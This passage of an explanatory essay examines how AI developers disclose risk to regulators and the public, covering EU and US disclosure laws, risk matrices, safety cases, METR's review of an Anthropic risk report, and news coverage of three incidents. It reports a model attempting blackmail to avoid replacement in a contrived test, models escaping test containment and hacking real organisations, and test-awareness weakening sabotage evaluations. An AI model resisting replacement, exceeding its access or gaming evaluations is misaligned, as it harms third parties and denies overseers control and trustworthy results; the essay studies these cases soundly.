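Several laws already require AI developers to report on risk, though no regulator yet prescribes a fact box for chatbots. Officials receive some of this information in confidence, while the public gets a shorter version or nothing. The laws specify much of what the reports must contain but barely address whether the officials who read them can judge the risk.

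### What developers must disclose, and to whom

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires a risk management process throughout a high-risk system's life. After safeguards, the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable".

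The article gives no figure for acceptable risk and does not specify who decides what is acceptable. In practice the developer decides first, because it runs the process, and for most high-risk uses outside regulated products it also checks its own compliance. The developer must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, so an inspector can at least find out whether it relaxed a threshold after seeing the results.

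Article 13 covers the instructions for use, which must give deployers (the organisations using the system) "concise, complete, correct and clear" information that they can understand. The instructions must include the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which using it may create risks. However, neither article expressly requires the developer to tell anyone how much residual risk it accepted. The Commission's 2021 proposal included such a requirement ("Those residual risks shall be communicated to the user"), but the final law omits it. A bank that buys a system for screening loan applications may therefore learn when the system tends to fail without learning how much failure its developer considered tolerable. The instructions are for the bank, so a customer whose application it refuses may never see them.

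The high-risk rules do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The amendment did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office has had its full enforcement role since 2 August 2026, as ComplexDiscovery reported. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, a developer sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and under which foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. Officials can check those conditions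 against later events. The public has a much weaker claim to this information, because developers need to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

American states have gone further in requiring publication.

| Rule | What the developer provides | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 13 | Risk management records; instructions for use | Authorities; organisations using the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
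| EU code of practice | Model report; sometimes a summary | AI Office; sometimes the public | Voluntary, but the law behind it is enforceable |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and a report with each new model; summaries of risks from internal use | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework; reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | The public; a new state office | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

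Under SB 53, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report that accompanies a new model, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

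California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic uses the same term for "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and says it handles the legal definitions in separate documents. The risk of an attack that kills 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but probably not under Anthropic's definition. A legislator who reads that catastrophic risk is "low" therefore has to find out which definition the company is using. GovAI nevertheless considers the contents of Anthropic's risk reports broadly consistent with what companies are expected to provide under California law and the EU code.

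At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, adds outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know the standards.

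### What medical devices add

Makers of medical devices have had to explain residual risk for much longer. The current edition of the international standard ISO 14971, from 2019, requires a manufacturer to tell users about significant residual risks even if it judges the overall residual risk acceptable. The proposed AI Act included this duty, but lawmakers removed it before the act became law.

The guidance that accompanies the standard distinguishes information for safety from disclosure of residual risk. Information for safety tells users what to do or avoid, such as "Do not use near an MRI scanner". Disclosure of residual risk describes what may still go wrong when users follow the instructions, so that a doctor and patient can weigh that risk against the benefit. The warning "AI can make mistakes. Check important information" combines the two but gives too little detail for either purpose.

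In the United States, the FDA also recommends testing whether people can use a device safely with its actual labels and instructions. Its 2016 guidance on human factors calls for at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Testers watch participants carry out critical tasks, ask them about essential information in the instructions, and interview them about any errors. If a misunderstanding affects 1 user in 10, the chance that at least one of 15 participants shows it is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79 per cent. If it affects 1 in 100, the chance is only 14 per cent, so a test with 15 people is likely to find common misunderstandings but miss rare ones.

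Article 13 requires "comprehensible" instructions but does not require the developer to test them on anyone. A regulator could borrow the FDA's test without waiting for better science on catastrophic risk, because the test measures whether people understand a document, whatever its subject. The rest of the FDA's approach to medical devices is harder to transfer. An infusion pump has a stated purpose and a known group of users, so its maker can list the critical tasks. The FDA has kept to that approach for AI, and its January 2025 draft guidance includes a sample model card for devices with a defined medical use.

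### How officials respond to evidence

Many of the experiments described so far recruited patients, students or members of the public. Officials may do better because they work with evidence, or worse because they have less time and stronger commitments. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested how well American officials' judgements reflect the size of an effect. In 2021, 192 federal employees from 22 agencies took part, according to *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, a summary by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government team that worked on the experiment.

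Toma and Bell showed each official six imaginary government programmes, randomly varying how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only an intermediate one. The officials valued each programme by giving the highest cost at which they would support funding it. Toma and Bell combined the three features into a measure of impact and calculated the elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which an official's valuation rises when impact rises by 1 per cent. An elasticity of 1 would mean that valuations rose in proportion to impact.

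The elasticity of officials' valuations with respect to impact was 0.33. Showing them two similar programmes side by side raised it, as did an "impact calculator" that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. The table's last column is calculated on the assumption that the elasticity stays constant, so that valuation is proportional to impact raised to the power of the elasticity.

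| Readers and format | Elasticity | Valuation when impact is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Officials, no aid | 0.33 | 2.1 times as large |
| Officials, impact calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times as large |
| Officials, two programmes side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times as large |
| Public, no aid | 0.21 | 1.6 times as large |
| Public, with an aid | 0.42 | 2.6 times as large |

In a similar online experiment with 500 members of the American public, using both aids together roughly doubled the gain. More numerate participants were also more sensitive to impact.

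Part of the low elasticity must come from the difficulty of the sums, because the calculator changed officials' answers by only doing arithmetic on numbers they already had. Some of it may reflect preferences rather than mistakes. An official might value launching a programme at all, or reasonably think that the first thousand beneficiaries matter more than the tenth thousand. In a separate question about obstacles to using evidence, officials most often chose uncertainty about how to act on it and difficulty interpreting what it implied.

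This experiment is among the most useful for AI disclosure because it tested calibration directly, by varying the evidence and measuring whether judgements changed with it. But it concerned the benefits of social programmes, and nobody knows whether officials are equally insensitive to the size of a harm. If they are, an official who reads that a new model exposes ten times as many people to a risk might become only about twice as concerned.

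A developer could imitate both aids. It could show a new model's results beside its predecessor's on the same test, or results with and without safeguards, and it could convert a failure rate into expected failures per year. However, a comparison with the previous model may draw attention away from the absolute risk, which could be high for both, and a calculator gives a precise-looking answer even when its inputs are guesses.

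According to a summary on a World Bank blog, officials familiar with a programme's subject were more sensitive to its impact, but those who said they had experience with evaluation were not. The finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that a regulator may gain more from staff who know AI than from general training in statistics.

### Precision, framing and politics

Officials learn from research. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort et al. worked with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. They found that the officials would pay for the results of evaluations and changed their beliefs after seeing them. Briscese and List found that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a programme adjusted their views after seeing evidence that it did not work.

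Officials pay less attention to how precise the evidence is. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville tested this in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at development-bank workshops. Participants gave too little weight to confidence intervals and changed their minds more after good news than after bad. If AI regulators do the same, a developer that prints a range beside an estimate would also have to state what the range means for the decision, for example, "The higher end of this range would exceed our own limit."

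Policymakers also seem to care more about whether evidence resembles their own situation than about whether the study was sound. Toma and Bell cite two studies that found this, including one in which Nakajima asked education policymakers to choose between pairs of research studies. A test in a lifelike simulated office might therefore impress an official more than a better controlled test in an artificial setting.

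Elected politicians are as open to framing as other people. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' choices about risk depended strongly on whether the options were described as gains or losses, and they were more inclined than other citizens to stick with existing policies and failing investments. A figure such as "96.9 per cent success" is therefore probably as likely to mislead a legislator as a patient.

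Giving politicians more evidence can backfire. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) showed 954 Danish politicians data on the performance of service providers. When the providers were labelled public or private, politicians tended to misread figures that contradicted their views on privatisation. The researchers expected additional evidence to correct this, but it made politicians rely more on their prior attitudes. AI has been less partisan than many subjects in the United States, so the effect may be weaker there for now. The result is still a reason not to respond to a sceptical committee by sending it much more evidence.

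### What a coloured grid hides

Governments and companies often summarise risks for officials in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each hazard goes into one cell, usually coloured from green to red. Separating likelihood from severity seems to solve one problem with single-word ratings, but the format introduces several others.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent. It can give identical ratings to very different risks, and higher ratings to smaller risks than to larger ones. If the likelier hazards tend to be less severe, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random.

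Suppose a risk matrix has one row for likelihoods of 0.2 to 1 per cent, another for 1 to 5 per cent, and a column for 100 to 500 deaths. One hazard has a 1.1 per cent chance of killing 110 people, and another has a 0.9 per cent chance of killing 490. Both fall in the same column, but the first gets the higher rating because its likelihood is just above 1 per cent. Its expected toll is 1.2 deaths, compared with 4.4 for the second.

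The axis labels can also mislead readers. In the UK's National Risk Register, each likelihood category covers probabilities about five times as high as the one below, but a 2017 version numbered the levels from 1 to 5. Readers who multiply these labels can rank two risks in the wrong order. The next table assumes that impact also rises fivefold at each level, and its last column uses the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 to match those steps.

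| Risk | Likelihood level | Impact level | Product of 1–5 labels | Product of 1–625 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common but minor | 5 | 1 | 5 | 625 |
| Rarer and slightly worse | 3 | 2 | 6 | 125 |

The first risk is five times as large as the second but gets the lower score with the ordinary labels.

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested several redesigned matrices on 2,699 people in two randomised experiments about floods. The hardest part was 18 questions in which participants had to compare risks, for instance before and after a flood defence. In the first experiment, people given a standard matrix did not score significantly better than people given a short paragraph (7.6 and 7.2 correct answers). Those given a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right scored slightly better than those given the paragraph.

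In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the labels and whether they explained each level in a separate key or on the axes. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

| Format | Key, 1–5 labels | Key, 1–625 labels | On axes or in text, 1–5 labels | On axes or in text, 1–625 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.6 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Matrix with growing cells | 7.4 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
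| Text | 7.2 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 9.2 |

The 1–625 labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4 (d ≈ 0.7). Everyone had read that each level was five times the one before, so the labels mostly saved them from remembering this and doing the arithmetic. The benefit remained when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the labels. Text with these labels and a key also did about as well as the best grids, which suggests that showing the true scale in numbers matters more than using a grid.

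The best group got only 11 of 18 questions right. The participants were members of the public, not risk managers, and the flood risks were called simply A and B. These results give officials a reason to ask for labels that show the true steps, but they don't guarantee that officials will read the matrix well with those labels.

Colour can also mislead. The Winton Centre at Cambridge, where Sutherland and colleagues did their research, found that people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people showed this bias most. An official might pay to move a small risk from yellow to green instead of making a much larger reduction in a risk that would stay red. The centre advises against using colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

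The colours in a risk matrix also express a judgement about which risks are tolerable. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* explains that in workplace safety, green generally means acceptable, red means highly undesirable or intolerable, and yellow means that the organisation should reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable before deciding. An AI developer that colours its own matrix is therefore making a value judgement that belongs to the official.

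### How a safety case can mislead

A safety case gives officials the reasoning that a matrix leaves out. But it is written to support a conclusion, and a reader who checks only whether each claim has some support may accept a case that misses the real danger. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for supporting evidence. She argues that they should try to show that it is unsafe.

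The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the design flaws behind the fire and was full of errors. Most people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated preparing the case as paperwork. The contractor had left many hazards unresolved, and neither the customer nor its independent adviser read the documents critically enough to notice how much was missing.

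People find it hard to notice what an argument omits. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed this in *Fault Trees*, an experiment with diagrams of why a car might fail to start. Some participants saw a full diagram, while others saw one without several main branches, such as the ignition system. Based on the first group's answers, the second group should have put about 47 per cent of failures under "all other problems", but they put only 14 per cent there. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of error. An official who reads a developer's list of eight claims faces a similar task, although a safety case is more complex than a fault tree. The official also has much less experience of how AI systems fail than a mechanic has of how cars fail.

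A second trap is to count passed tests without asking whether an unsafe system would have passed them too. Suppose an official thinks it 80 per cent likely that a model is safe, and a safe model would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time. If an unsafe model would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass should raise her confidence to:

(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.97, or 97 per cent

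If an unsafe model would recognise the test and pass 80 per cent of the time, a pass should raise an official's confidence that the model is safe only to 83 per cent. The safety case may report the same "pass" whether an unsafe model would pass often or rarely. The official therefore learns more by asking how often an unsafe model would pass than by asking for another test result.

In *Safety Cases We Can Check* (2026), Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, points out that outsiders can't confirm that the model a company tested is the one people are using, or that the published transcripts are complete. Tang proposes giving each released model a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the model changes, and recording the safety tests in tamper-proof form. The company would also deposit a copy of the model for later checking. These measures would prevent this kind of deception,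 but someone else would still have to assess the quality of the company's argument.

### What METR saw that an official would not

One section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concludes that Claude Opus 4.6 poses a "very low" risk of catastrophe through automated research, because the model was far from able to do all the work of Anthropic's researchers. An outside review by METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion.

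Anthropic had run several tests, but most could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model had come close to the maximum score on one set of research tasks. On another it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence if the score had been below 0.6. The argument therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better software tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

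An official would probably take this as a unanimous expert verdict. METR, which saw the questionnaire and exchanged messages with Anthropic about it, found several reasons to give the result less weight.

| What METR found | Could an outsider have known? |
|---|---|
| Only 16 people answered | Yes, from the risk report |
| The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent | Partly; the risk report mentions a 50 per cent threshold but not the list of answers |
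| Five people first gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify | Yes, but only from the separate system card |
| One of the five never directly answered the question | No |
| The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help rule a danger level in or out | No |
| One table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" | No |

The second row shows the most serious problem. If all 16 people had privately thought the chance was 40 per cent, they would all have answered "Unlikely", and the report would have contained the same sentence. A careful official could have worked this out from the 50 per cent threshold, but she could not have discovered that an answer was missing, which made the published sentence inaccurate. METR proposed saying instead that 15 participants, after follow-up, put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not directly answer.

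METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by 19 per cent. METR found a gap in the argument that no survey could fill. AI might run every experiment while humans chose the direction of research, which would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress dangerously. An official could have spotted this gap without confidential material, but only by asking what else might lead to the same harm.

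Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any public report, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Headlines saying that METR backed Anthropic's conclusion and that METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate would both be accurate, but a legislator who saw only one of them would be badly informed.

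For each main claim in the report, METR's table gives separate verdicts on the reasoning, on whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, and on whether METR agrees. On the claim of very low risk, METR found "significant issues" with the reasoning but marked "agree" for the conclusion. A nonexpert can use these verdicts without following the dispute over the survey, though METR has not tested whether nonexperts interpret them correctly.

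### How far outside review can help

A similar case had arisen in March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed with the rating of "very low but not negligible" but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results, and it noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR too would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An official deciding whether to allow a model's release would not have that evidence.

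Outside reviewers can help because they see evidence that the public can't see and that few legislators have the staff to use. For a pilot review, METR (2025) received an unredacted report and a draft internal critique, and interviewed key employees.

This help has limits. METR began its official review of the automated research section on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR explicitly excluded from its conclusions. Anthropic could also veto publication, as it could with METR's later review of the August report.

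External review also remains largely optional. Anthropic's policy requires it only when a model is "highly capable" and the company has significantly redacted the model's report. GovAI describes that capability bar as very high. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August report, in which the misalignment rating rose to "low". Mowshowitz noted that it had not and thought it should next time. METR did examine one section of that report, but a company that can choose the reviewer, the sections and the terms keeps much of the control that makes self-reporting hard to trust.

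A review may be most useful to a nonexpert official as a source of questions. Even if she doesn't know how to measure automated research, she can ask a company what the lowest possible answer on its survey was, how many people changed their answers, or what evidence from outside the company supports the rating.

### Testing officials on a real system card

No well-known trial has given regulators or legislators a real frontier system card and measured whether they judged the risk correctly. Of the nearest substitutes, Toma and Bell studied real officials but not AI. Bogucka and colleagues had compliance experts read about two supermarket AI systems rather than a frontier model. The experts wrote better emails with a short card than with a full report, but the study did not test their judgement. Sutherland and colleagues tested comprehension properly, but on the public.

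Some of these effects probably run in the same direction when officials read frontier cards. Officials are likely to find comparisons and calculated totals easier to use than scattered figures, and there is no sign that their position protects them from framing. The size of the effects is unknown, because a frontier card is far longer than anything in these experiments, its risks are less certain, and its readers may have advisers or a political stake in the conclusion.

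METR's review would make a good basis for the missing trial because researchers could compare participants' judgments with its verdicts. They could give the February section on automated research to legislative staff and junior regulators, some with the report alone, some with a one-page summary from Anthropic, and some with METR's table of verdicts. They could prepare a second version of the section in which the survey was sound, with a hundred respondents, neutral questions and an option for chances below 1 per cent. Participants would rate the risk, rate the strength of the evidence separately, and list what they would ask the company. A helpful format should make officials more confident in the sound survey than in the real one.

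## Case reports: what happened when risk findings reached the public

Most people, and many officials, learn about system cards only through the news. In most experiments on formats, participants read the wording the researchers chose, so the results can't show how a finding changes as journalists shorten it. Case reports can show this if both the developer's wording and the news coverage are still available. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 meet that condition, and in one of them the developer's first account also turned out to be misleading.

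### Blackmail at a fictional company

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for its new models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its best-known passage, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, describes a test in which Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Testers gave the model invented emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

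When the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs. It did so even more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values. The 84 per cent therefore applies only to runs of one version of one invented scenario. As Fortune (2025) explained a month later, the testers had also left the model no real option except to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. The result shows what the model would do under that pressure, but not how often anyone would put it in that position.

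The headlines left out most of these conditions. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, includes the threat of removal but not the invented affair or the lack of alternatives. Someone who read no further might expect any chatbot to resort to blackmail if told it will be replaced, though the article's opening sentence makes clear that the behaviour occurred in testing. In its headline, The Decoder wrote that Opus 4 had "blackmailed an engineer", which sounds like a crime with a real victim.

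PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the figure in its headline as "84% of rollouts", without saying what the rollouts were. AI researchers use "rollout" to mean a single run of a test, but most other people use it to mean a product launch, so some readers may have thought that Claude would blackmail most of its customers.

Several articles were more careful than these headlines. In its May report, Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" but explained that it still mattered because it showed the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* stated directly below the headline that the affair was fabricated, although its first sentence said the model "isn't afraid" to use blackmail.

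A subtler error concerned why Anthropic had placed Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it called Level 3. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), the classification was largely about the model's ability to help people produce weapons. The Decoder opened its article by reporting that Anthropic was treating the model as safety-critical "after tests revealed some troubling behavior", including blackmail. Readers could easily conclude that the blackmail had led to the stricter safeguards, even though the article's next paragraph linked them to weapons.

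Readers of the May coverage might also have thought that only Claude behaved this way. Anthropic published further details of the research in June. Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment* that the company had by then tested 16 models and emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own. This correction was hardly reassuring, because it meant that people couldn't avoid the problem by choosing another company's chatbot.

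### A 10 per cent risk and a low one

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that AI could kill all humans. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also judged the risk from current models to be low.

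These two judgements are compatible, because the first covers a decade of increasingly capable systems and the second covers only the models that exist now. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles every year. Over ten years the total comes to about 10 per cent, and roughly half of that falls in the tenth year. Someone who expected this could call today's models low-risk and still think the industry was heading for disaster.

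Anthropic had already published a similar pair of judgements in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote that current risks remained low, but warned that without further progress its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic actions by significantly more advanced systems. Hubinger added a number and a time frame to that concern. Anyone who read the April "low" as a forecast for the next ten years would have misunderstood it, even without seeing any press coverage.

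The outlets differed in which parts of Hubinger's view they kept:

| Coverage | What the headline kept | What it lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* | The probability, the ten years and the source | The low risk from current models |
| Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* | The ten years and the source | "More than" |
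| KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) | The source | The probability; "within a decade" became "soon" |

Maxwell's headline is slightly less accurate than the one from Tom's Hardware, but her summary includes the most important qualifier, that current risks are low. The summary also presents the 10 per cent as the chance of disaster "without proper safeguards", a condition absent from the posts Stanciuc quotes. This makes the estimate less alarming because it implies that the 10 per cent doesn't already account for efforts to prevent disaster.

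Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduces the BBC's opening sentence, which handled the distinction well by tying Hubinger's estimate to how quickly AI is advancing. Readers could see that he was talking about where the technology is going.

Even a careful article can drop a qualifier. Stanciuc quotes Hubinger as writing that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". In the next paragraph, she paraphrases him as saying that his employer has no plan and is "not on a path to finding one", which turns his doubt about whether the company was on track into a statement that it was not. Readers of the whole article could compare the two versions, but anyone who repeated only the paraphrase would make Hubinger sound more certain than he was.

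Someone who saw only the KFBK headline could reasonably have thought the chatbot on their phone was close to killing everyone. If they then heard that Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk from its models "low" in a system card that same month, they might have concluded that the company was hiding what its own staff believed.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, blames the number itself. He argues that journalists and other nontechnical people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title assume it is an expert estimate. Yet no established field has a record of predicting such an event. Gold is right that the figure is nothing like a measured failure rate. But if Hubinger had kept it to himself, the public would not have known how worried the person responsible for addressing the problem was, which officials have good reason to want to know. Stanciuc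 reports the number and explains that it is a personal estimate, which seems better than withholding it.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The third case concerns the four break-ins during tests mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three in July 2026 and the fourth in August. It had published system cards before it discovered the break-ins and revised its explanation afterwards, so this case allows a different comparison.

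| Date in 2026 | Document | How Anthropic described such behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | System card for Mythos Preview | Its best-aligned model so far, but with rare misaligned actions that "can be very concerning" |
| 9 June | System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Occasional reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals; very low overall risk from misalignment |
| 30 July | First report on three incidents | Closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure |
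| 31 August | Update on security and alignment | An operational failure and two alignment problems, both of which earlier cards had described |
| 9 September | Assessment of four incidents | More severe than the behaviour in earlier cards, though not a new kind of misalignment |

A careful lay reader of the April and June cards might well have predicted part of this, that a Claude model would overstep its limits in another test. Anthropic wrote in the June card's opening summary that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and added on page 99 that the model had probed the boundaries of test environments in ways its task did not strictly require. The April card contained a more striking precedent. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of that card, testers told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secured environment. It succeeded, then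 published details of the escape on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

It would have been much harder to predict that real companies would be the victims. That depended on whether the tests were properly sealed, and Anthropic didn't know that some were not. The fourth incident took place in January and the earliest of the other three in April, so Claude had already broken into real systems when Anthropic published the June card. In that card, Anthropic reported that its automated monitoring had found no "overtly malicious actions" and described the monitoring as covering most internal traffic, including evaluation transcripts.

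In its August update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its containment and monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A sceptical reader in June could have asked what the monitoring covered, but the card's answer would not have revealed the gap.

The June card did contain one clue that information was missing. Anthropic had asked another of its models to compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions, and it included the resulting review in the card. The review noted that staff had expected that decisions to improve the model in other ways would probably cause some of the setbacks in its behaviour, and that the card did not describe the reasoning behind those decisions.

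In September, Anthropic disclosed what may have been part of the missing explanation. It had left some alignment training out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that the training made the model lazy, and employees found the resulting version much more usable. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. Someone who had read to page 103 in June could have known that part of the explanation was missing, but not what it was.

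### When the developer's account was wrong too

In its July 2026 report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic stated that its models had reached the internet through an open connection and had not deliberately tried to escape. It used the phrase "broken out" only for OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a sealed test in an incident OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier.

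ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) attributed the word "escaped" to Anthropic's description of Claude, and the full headline added "on their own". The article explained further down that Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (2026) also described an escape. Readers of either headline would have believed that Claude had broken through its containment, when the testers had left internet access open.

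*Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, left out two important facts. It did not mention the misconfiguration, so the models looked better at escaping than they had been. It also did not mention that one model had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, so the models looked better behaved than they had been.

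Lack of space was not always the problem. The headline of Sinkewicz (2026), *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*, is about as long as ABC's but contains no claim of an escape. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, listed the difference between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's among three points at the top of the article.

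In September Anthropic withdrew the central judgement of its July report, which had seemed careful beside the exaggerated press coverage. The company had written that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. It now concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and regretted relying solely on Claude's stated beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

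Later findings also weakened a second reassurance from July. Anthropic had emphasised that its newest model stopped once it identified its target as real. It said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that three incidents were too few to be confident. In September, it reported that the stop may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most reruns. ABC News had accurately reported the July version, so its readers received a misleading reassurance along with an exaggerated headline.

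The ABC headline therefore gave readers the wrong idea about the escape, but they were right to suspect that the models' own behaviour was part of the problem. Anthropic's July report described the open connection accurately but gave too favourable a view of the models, so the developer's report is an unreliable standard for judging coverage, particularly in the first days. A very attentive reader might still have doubted the July judgement, because the same report disclosed that Mythos 5 had at first reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, before persuading itself that the internet was simulated.

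The September assessment is partly reassuring. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done and no goals beyond the assigned task, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But it also wrote that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. That may be the most important fact it published about the incidents for someone deciding how much to trust the next system card. People who see an accident in a poorly understood system as a sign of worse to come would have had good reason to do so here.

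### How a finding gets shorter

In all three cases, people retelling the finding usually kept the most dramatic part and left out the conditions. They repeated "blackmail" without saying that the company was invented, "kill all humans" without saying that the risk from current models was low, and "hacked" without mentioning the open connection. A developer can expect people to leave out any condition stated in a separate sentence from the finding.

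Case reports can't show how many people these losses misled. Some readers will have seen only a headline, others will have read to the end, and many will have assumed that a story about AI blackmail was exaggerated. The cases are famous because the coverage was dramatic, so they are also a poor guide to how journalists treat an average finding. All three involve the same company, and journalists may treat its rivals differently. To measure the effect on readers, researchers could show people the headline, the full article or the original passage and ask factual questions, such as whether the blackmailed engineer existed.

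### The incentive against candour

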